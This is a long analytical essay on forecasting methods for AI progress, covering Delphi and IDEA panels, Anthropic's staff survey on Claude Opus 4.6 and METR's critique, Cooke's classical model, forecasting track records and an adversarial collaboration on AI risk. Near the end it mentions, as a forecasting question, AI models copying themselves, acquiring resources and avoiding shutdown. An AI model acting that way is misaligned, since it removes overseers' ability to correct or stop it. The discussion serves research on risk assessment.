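Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate people's estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. The review found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

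These totals don't show which part of Delphi helps. In some experiments, control groups who answered the same questions again without hearing from one another did as well as the Delphi groups or better. The Delphi groups in these studies had mostly seen only averages of one another's answers.

In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three groups of people who answered again after seeing other panelists' reasons, only means and medians, or nothing. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their estimates less than the other two groups did, but their changes tended to be in the right direction. People who saw only statistics made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate.

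This is a problem for experts with impressionistic evidence, because they can give one another little except numbers. Ideal reasoners can learn a great deal from numbers, but only if they know what each person believed at the start, and a panel's median doesn't reveal that. The median is probably most likely to mislead when most of the panel knows little about the question. Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow with staff of a computing company and naval personnel. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. If only one member of a panel has used an unreleased model, the others could likewise pull her towards their less informed opinion.

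Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They measured accuracy before and after discussion, which lets us separate the effect of averaging from everything that came later. They asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, and could eventually check 13 of them. Fifty-eight people, in eight groups, completed both rounds. The table gives the median error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible score on a question.

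| | Individuals | Groups, after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| After discussion | 0.035 | 0.027 |

Averaging alone cut the error from 0.042 to 0.032 before anyone had spoken, and the second round cut it to 0.027. So about two thirds of the improvement came from averaging, which works just as well when nobody can explain their estimate.

Averaging did not reduce overconfidence, though. In the first round, the 80% ranges of both individuals and groups contained the truth only 69% of the time. After the discussion, the groups' ranges contained it 77% of the time. Experts who can't exchange reasons may therefore get a better central estimate from averaging but still have ranges that are too narrow.

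Some of the second-round gain came from correcting mistakes and misunderstandings rather than from exchanging reasons. One participant had entered a starfish density of 60 after confusing it with the percentage of coral cover, and corrected the figure to 0.6. Hemming and colleagues attribute the very large improvements on that question mostly to clearing up ambiguous wording. The researcher could make corrections like these without explaining her impressions. The study also had no control group, so a second look at the questions may have helped even without feedback or discussion.

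Graefe's *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* compared the four methods among people who had no separate knowledge to exchange. When 227 people used them to answer ten factual questions, the methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Experts with tacit evidence do have separate knowledge, but if they can't communicate it, the choice of method may matter almost as little for them.

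### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's policy required a formal argument that the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own were acceptably low. The automated tests could no longer rule this out, because the model had reached the limit on most of them. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show the model was not capable enough, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61.

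Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model therefore relies mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, given better tools and supporting software ("scaffolding"), was more than 50% likely to become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, but for this one Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, while lighter users may not know the model well.

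At first, 11 people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Some of the five who gave higher answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere, for instance by saying the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

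But one of the five had never directly answered the threshold question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review of the risk report, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have said that 15 people gave answers below 50% and one did not directly answer.

The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assumes that Anthropic will correct this mistake, but still finds serious problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have ticked that box whether they put the probability at 45% or 1%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

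METR also doubted that the staff could give calibrated answers, because developers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work. It especially doubted that the staff could judge how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools.

The survey's wording may have pushed people towards low answers. Its title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", named the stricter safety level at stake, and its opening line described it as a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor issue, along with the small sample and the decision to question only the people who had given high answers. METR had seen only summaries of those conversations, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

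Questioning only one side can distort a result even without pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think replacement is likely, and each person has a one in four chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, six people will say "likely", three of them because they misread the question. If the company talks only to these six, those three will correct themselves, leaving three "likely" answers when there should be four. The fourth person misread the question and said "unlikely", so nobody will talk to them.

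Follow-up questions are harder for an employee who senses that the model is nearly good enough but can't say why. They may find it easier to become "more pessimistic" than to defend the feeling to a colleague. Anthropic had good reason to check the contradictory answers, but it could have learned more by asking all 16 people which tasks they had in mind. According to the system card, the question was about each person's own domain, so the two who said replacement was already possible might have been right about their own work but not about everyone else's.

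METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any field of research that could pose such risks. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

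METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. It suggested tracking the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and the company's spending on research as additional evidence.

### The same survey under IDEA's rules

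IDEA would change the question as well as the answer options, because two employees with the same impression of a model can disagree about what "drop-in replacement" means. A facilitator could instead ask, "Of the next 20 projects your team would give a new entry-level researcher, how many could Opus 4.6 complete to the same standard after two engineers spend three months improving its tools?" Each employee would give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence. The facilitator would then ask for the probability that the number is at least 18, again with a lowest, highest and best estimate.

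| | Anthropic's survey | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the safety level at stake | "Research projects and Opus 4.6" |
| Lowest possible answer | "<50%" | 0% |
| Follow-up | Five people with higher answers | All 16, in two groups of eight |
| Person in charge | The company | An outside facilitator |
| Final answer | A revised answer after direct contact | A private second estimate from everyone |
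| Missing answer | Counted as "no" | Reported as missing |
| Result that would rule the capability out | Not fixed in advance | Fixed before the first round |

In the discussion, the facilitator would question people with low estimates as closely as people with high ones. An employee who had no reason to offer could still name the projects she had in mind and say how many hours she had used the model and whether it was the final version. (Anthropic's risk report notes that some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions.) She would then repeat or revise her estimate in private. The company would publish all the estimates from both rounds, without names, along with the median.

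This would take longer. The reef study took five weeks, though Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace most of that. The process also would not remove a bias that all 16 employees share. But Anthropic would at least know whether its staff thought the chance was 1% or 45%. It could later give the model some of the 20 projects and compare the results with the estimates.

### Panels on AI risk

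*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used IDEA to estimate risks from AI. Cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems, and estimated the probability that a criminal group with this model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating the question with harder and harder tasks produced a curve linking benchmark results to risk.

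*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this approach to whole attacks. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses has ten risk factors, and each expert had to judge every factor for five benchmark tasks. That required 50 best guesses, 50 ranges and 50 written reasons for a single type of attack, and at least two rounds of work over weeks or months. With so much to do, experts will probably write short or formulaic reasons, even when they could say more.

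*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out similar rules. The median summarizes the first-round estimates, and the discussion concentrates on disagreements. Experts don't have to reach consensus or change their estimates, so an expert whose estimate relies on an impression can keep that estimate.

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks and wrote comments in the second and third rounds. The researchers published three to five comments on each risk, chosen partly for being clear and for making a point that several experts had made. These criteria help readers but exclude experts whose reasons are unusual or hard to put into words. The study's pilot was better suited to tacit knowledge. Six experts thought aloud while they filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers revised the definitions of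 severity after listening to them.

Because panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried using language models in place of the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores this approach for risk estimates and mentions an earlier study in which AI ratings of future scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but had a positive bias. A language model can give a fluent reason for every number, but this only appears to solve the problem of experts who cannot state their reasons. The model has not spent months working with an unreleased system, so it lacks the evidence that makes such an expert worth consulting.

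### Making tacit evidence partly shareable

The professor could learn more from an afternoon working with the researcher than from another round of questionnaires. They would give the unreleased model a series of problems, and before seeing each answer, both would write down the probability that it would be correct. The researcher may be unable to explain why she trusts the model with proofs but not with experimental design, but her predictions would show the pattern. When their predictions differed widely, they could discuss that one case, which is easier than explaining a general impression.

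Joint sessions can also cover models that don't exist yet. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a research note on simulating work with models that can do 200-hour tasks. People who disagree about 2028 could try such a simulation together and record where they think the human was still needed. This would show whether they disagree about what future models will be able to do or about how much those abilities would help with research.

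A session gives both people the same new evidence, so they should count that evidence only once when they later combine their estimates, as they would with a public demonstration they had both watched.

Agreeing on example tasks works even when the professor isn't allowed to use the model. He and the researcher could choose ten tasks and, before seeing any results, write down how likely the model would be to succeed at each one if the claim is true and if it is false. The company would then disclose only which tasks the model completed. If he thinks the model has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, he knows in advance that a success should triple his odds that the claim is true.

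If the researcher shows him ten impressive transcripts, they could be the only ten she has. Choosing the examples in advance also deals with this problem, as does drawing them at random. Suppose she says that about 30% of her 500 sessions impressed her, and he picks ten at random. If she is right, and he is impressed by the same things, there is about a 62% chance that at least three of the ten will impress him. If only 5% of her sessions were impressive, the chance is about 1%. He can check her overall impression fairly well by reading one fiftieth of the record.

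Sometimes she may be unsure whether she is reacting to the model's work or to its reputation. A colleague could test this by giving her 20 pairs of answers, one from the unreleased model and one from a public model, without labels and in random order. If she picked out the unreleased model's answer in 16 of the 20 pairs, she would almost certainly be detecting a real difference, because she would do that well by guessing only 0.6% of the time. The professor could judge which answer in each of the same pairs would be more useful for research. If she can tell the models apart but he prefers each about equally often, the difference she senses may be one of style, or he may be missing something that matters. They could find out which by having a third person try to build on the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

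## Can track records and test questions show whose judgement to weight?

A researcher who can pick out the unreleased model's answers in a blind test has noticed something real about it, but she may still be bad at forecasting what it will lead to. The professor can check her forecasting without seeing her evidence, by comparing her earlier forecasts with what happened or asking her for new ones about results they will both learn soon.

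### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke turned this kind of check into a formula, known as the classical model. Besides the client's questions, experts answer "seed questions" from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the organizers already have them or will get them soon. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a value she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how to turn these answers into weights.

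An expert's three numbers cut the scale into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let *pᵢ* be these expected shares, *sᵢ* the shares that actually occurred, and *M* the number of seed questions. The mismatch between the two is

mismatch = 2*M* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Statisticians approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

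An expert could stay calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how narrow they are. For one question,

information = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is the share of the whole plausible range that each interval covers. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over that range scores zero. The expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score.

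Suppose the researcher and the professor predict how public models that are about to be released will score on ten new tests, each marked from 0 to 100%.

| | Researcher | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical low value, median and high value | 40%, 50%, 60% | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| True scores in each of the four intervals | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Information | 1.15 | 0.23 |
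| Product | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Weight | 28% | 72% |

Her ranges should have contained about nine of the ten scores but contained only six, so he gets most of the weight even though his ranges are three times as wide. If six scores had fallen outside her ranges, three on each side, her calibration would have dropped to 0.002 and her weight to about 1%. Calibration scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information scores differ much less, so information scores affect the weights mainly when experts have similar calibration. The model can also give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off.

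To apply these weights to the claim about 2028, the organizers would ask both experts for a range of dates by which an AI system will have trained its successor. If her answers imply a 60% chance that this happens before the end of 2028 and his imply 11%, the weighted average is 25%. Their combined evidence supported 43%, assuming that each had interpreted their own evidence correctly. Her poor record is a good reason to doubt that assumption. But the weights measure how well people handle uncertainty in general, and the professor receives 72% of the weight despite having no experience of the unreleased model.

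A score based on ten questions is also crude. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same ranges and differ only in four medians. One expert gets those four answers exactly right, but her calibration score is 0.39 instead of 0.83 because of how the formula counts answers that fall on the boundary between two intervals. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences.

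### Do the weights work on new questions?

Some check on experts is clearly useful. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015. It is harder to establish whether weighting experts by their test results improves the combined forecast, because clients usually ask about things that nobody will observe for a long time.

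In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated experts' weights from 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. On the product of calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted forecasts had calibration scores only about 75% as high as the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher overall because they were twice as informative. A client who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

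In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. To check performance, Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

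Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased, and illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%, leaving 32% for the tail we removed. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so the test makes the weights look worse than they are.

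*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) instead split the questions of 13 older studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The comparisons are not quite independent, because each study supplied the same experts twice. Cooke is also defending his own method, though the 2017 result points the same way with newer data. All of these tests show that skill carries over from some seed questions to similar ones, but they can't show that it carries over to the questions the client cares about.

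Clemen's worry about honesty is also partly justified. An expert whose ten ranges all contain the truth, with half the answers above her medians, has a calibration score of 0.55. If one answer falls above her range and another falls below, the score rises to 0.83. A confident expert could therefore raise her calibration score by deliberately giving two absurd ranges.

Cooke replies that rewarding honest individual answers and producing accurate combinations are different goals. In his example, two forecasters each give chances of rain from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. It always rains when the second gives a chance above 50%, and never when she gives one below 50%. A common score for individual forecasts rates the second forecaster higher, at 0.835 to 0.665, which Cooke counts against that score. But a listener who knew her record would also want her forecasts,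 because he could treat her 55% as a certainty. An AI insider who is always too optimistic by the same amount would be valuable in the same way, but the classical model could discard her.

### Seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are predictions in the same field and format as the main question. They recommend at least 15 and warn against questions that test memory. They see no reason to assume that someone who does well at one type of task will do well at another. They cite studies suggesting that experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

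Benchmarks are the obvious source of test questions for AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, most of them junior and recruited online, who forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was too high on a programming benchmark and too low on a cybersecurity one. Some forecasters also gave ranges that were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure. These ranges contained it 81% of the time on average across five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. So even within AI, people who seem well calibrated about one thing can be overconfident about another.

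Benchmark questions also don't test some of the most important disagreements. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away. They could predict identical benchmark scores, because they differ largely over how much we can infer from those scores about progress towards transformative AI. In the survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected it later.

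Better seed questions would be about how well benchmark performance carries over to real work. The organizers could ask how many of 20 software projects will accept a new model's code without changes, how much time the model will save in a randomized trial, or how many of a laboratory's routine experiments it will complete in a month without help. These questions are closer to the 2028 claim, though they still concern systems that assist researchers. An AI that ran a whole research programme might fail or succeed for reasons that none of these questions cover.

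The researcher could also answer questions about the unreleased model. An outsider bound to secrecy would collect her ranges, compare them with the company's internal results and publish only her scores. The calibration formula uses only the four counts, so the company could release "1, 3, 3, 3" without disclosing any test results.

### Who was right about AI so far

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

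| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how many of the four outcomes we count as independent. If all four were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If we count them as a single outcome, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

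Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. People's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a reader could not have used even a good record on these questions to decide whose view of 2100 to adopt.

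*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, starting from an article of Benjamin Todd's own that critics had dismissed as hype. Unlike the tournament's organizers, Todd chose many of his questions after the answers were known. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved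 one in September 2026.

Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. His forecasts of how much AI would be used at work and how long a task it could complete were more accurate, and so far he has been right to expect little effect on employment.

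His verdict on company leaders is the least precise. He says that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. At 18 months, the leaders were wrong by a factor of three, which is a large error for a short-term forecast. "Almost everyone" is also too strong, since the people in Epoch AI's survey were close on most benchmarks for 2025.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If AI took 15 months to reach a level that the scenario had it reach in ten, the pace would be 67%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and a note added in July raised this to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, though much closer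 than most forecasts. It depicted what its team regarded as the most likely single course of events, and Lifland's own median dates were later.

Their grade depends heavily on how they calculated it. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Progress on the length of coding tasks was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their original model but only 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% after dropping some older predictions, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of those forecasts had predicted far too much progress, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in questions. There is no public figure for another of their measures, how much AI speeds up software research, so the graders had to estimate it,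 partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The pace on that measure fell because they lowered their estimate of its starting value.

### Did the insiders know something?

Company leaders may have come closest in this record because they had seen unreleased models, but other explanations fit the record about as well. If access to those models was the reason, the professor should give more weight to the researcher's 60%.

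The forecasters with the best records may have been lucky. Suppose that people with private evidence have an 80% chance of correctly predicting whether progress will be faster or slower than most people expect, and that people without it have a 50% chance. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a forecaster has private evidence would be 62% confident after one correct call (a likelihood ratio of 1.6) and 87% confident after four independent ones. Forecasters have had dozens of AI questions to answer since 2022, but most of the answers depended on the same general speed of progress, so they may count as little more than one or two independent calls.

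Some people are also optimistic about technology in general and happened to be right about AI. The tournament gives some support to this explanation, because experts expected more from both AI and carbon capture than superforecasters did, but were closer to the truth only about AI. The experts on each topic were different people, though, so the pattern may reflect specialists' optimism about their own fields. Company leaders also have a financial reason to be optimistic. A better test of private evidence would be whether insiders predicted which things would progress slowly. In 2025, scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose less than forecasters expected, while AI companies' revenue rose much more than expected. General optimism alone would not explain how someone predicted both.

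The simplest explanation is that the most accurate people extended public trends. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that continued the existing trend, and the median forecast was not clearly better than the formula. Todd attributes his early errors to two mistakes with public data. He expected the faster trend that began in 2024 to weaken, and he underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected a score of 10% to rise to something closer to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, without access to secret models, and his forecasts improved.

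In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) also credits the best AI forecasters with taking such graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, reasoning models and agents, but wrongly expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027* wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo concludes that these forecasters' advantage will shrink as politics and economics increasingly determine what happens with AI. The claim about 2028 is mostly technical, but a government could delay the event by restricting AI research.

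### AI forecasters as a comparison

AI forecasting systems work from public material, so they can show how much of an insider's accuracy requires private evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they drew level in July 2026 on this test, which consists mostly of ordinary questions about the world. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, during the summer. Its author once expected AI systems to be held back by their lack of tacit knowledge, but now thinks such knowledge matters less than he had assumed. People often rely on it because they lack time for analysis, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour.

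The comparison with humans is still disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the benchmark relies on an outdated sample of human forecasts, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench questions for which forecasters receive the current prediction-market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested clearly beat that price. A system can therefore do well on those questions by copying the price, which reflects what traders know, including any insiders among them.

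AI forecasters have done worse on questions about AI. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. They may have made one large error that affects many related questions, in which case their methods could still be sound. Or AI may be a field where the usual method, starting from historical frequencies, works less well than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. The blog's author asked researchers whether telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress would fix the problem. They said the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would lead to.

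An insider can therefore beat an AI forecaster on these questions just by being more optimistic, so the professor needs a trend line as a second comparison. Suppose the researcher answers ten independent yes-or-no questions about the next model and gives 75% to each outcome that occurs. An AI system using public information gives each of them 60%, and a formula that extends public trends gives each 74%. Her record is about nine times as good as the AI system's by likelihood ratio, since (75/60)¹⁰ = 9.3. Against the formula, the ratio is only 1.14, so the professor could have nearly matched her by extending a published trend. If the formula had also given 60%, he would have much better reason to think that she had learned something from her months with unreleased models.

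## What happened when disagreeing AI experts argued and forecast together?

The researcher and the professor could also spend two months arguing, with a moderator to keep the discussion civil. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged almost exactly this in April and May 2023 for 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

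### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

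The participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with an opponent. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions that might settle the dispute. The sceptics had extra reading and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

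| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but that figure exaggerates the convergence. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times at the end.

Much of the change in estimates also had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three cited growing attention to AI risk or the prospect of regulation in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another found a comparison with the extinction of earlier human species less bleak than expected.

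A few sceptics did treat other people's estimates as data. One doubled a forecast because most of the others were higher, but had already cut it so far that it ended at 0.02%. Another said on a call that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realized the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. Hanson's theorem is about predicting someone else's next estimate, but by similar reasoning, a person who expects to raise their own estimate later should raise it now.

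Experts in other fields don't reliably change their minds either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. At least some of those scholars could learn from new experiments, whereas no experiment could test forecasts for the year 2100.

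### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged enough or had misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why their opponents worried about fast progress and the difficulty of giving an AI system safe goals.

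In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against a misunderstanding, but in their conclusion they call it "strong" evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument accurately without having the experience that makes it persuasive. For example, a superforecaster who has watched many dramatic predictions fail may distrust a long chain of reasoning about AI, but explaining that distrust to others does not give them the experience behind it.

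### How to score a crux

Another possible explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then worked out how likely each person would consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

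The best cruxes are questions on which two people expect different answers but largely agree about what each answer would mean. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that a public model will reproduce a published research result without help by the end of 2027, and the professor thinks there is a 15% chance. A success would move their estimates for 2028 to 70% and 50%, and a failure would move them to 20% and 4%. The gap between their estimates is 49 percentage points, but it would fall to 20 after a success or 16 after a failure.

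The cruxes in the study were much weaker. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows how it would affect two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
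| Probability of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To find the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22%. Weighting the last two rows by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap.

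Their own measure also takes account of ratios, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in percentage points. For two estimates *p* and *q*, it amounts to

disagreement = (*p* − *q*) × log₁₀(odds of *p* ÷ odds of *q*)

This measure of disagreement adds up what each person would expect to gain, on a logarithmic score, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. For Blake and Yael, it is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 if METR finds the abilities and 0.401 if it does not. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.466, so resolving the crux should remove about 5% of their disagreement.

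Only Blake should expect the gap to narrow even this much. By Yael's own probabilities, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points. By Blake's, it is 20.9, because Blake thinks Yael's probability for the finding is twice what it should be and so expects the answer to make Yael less worried.

A crux can also widen a disagreement. One question asked whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. This is a problem when evidence cannot be shared, because people who cannot inspect it have to rely on someone who can, and the two groups trusted different people.

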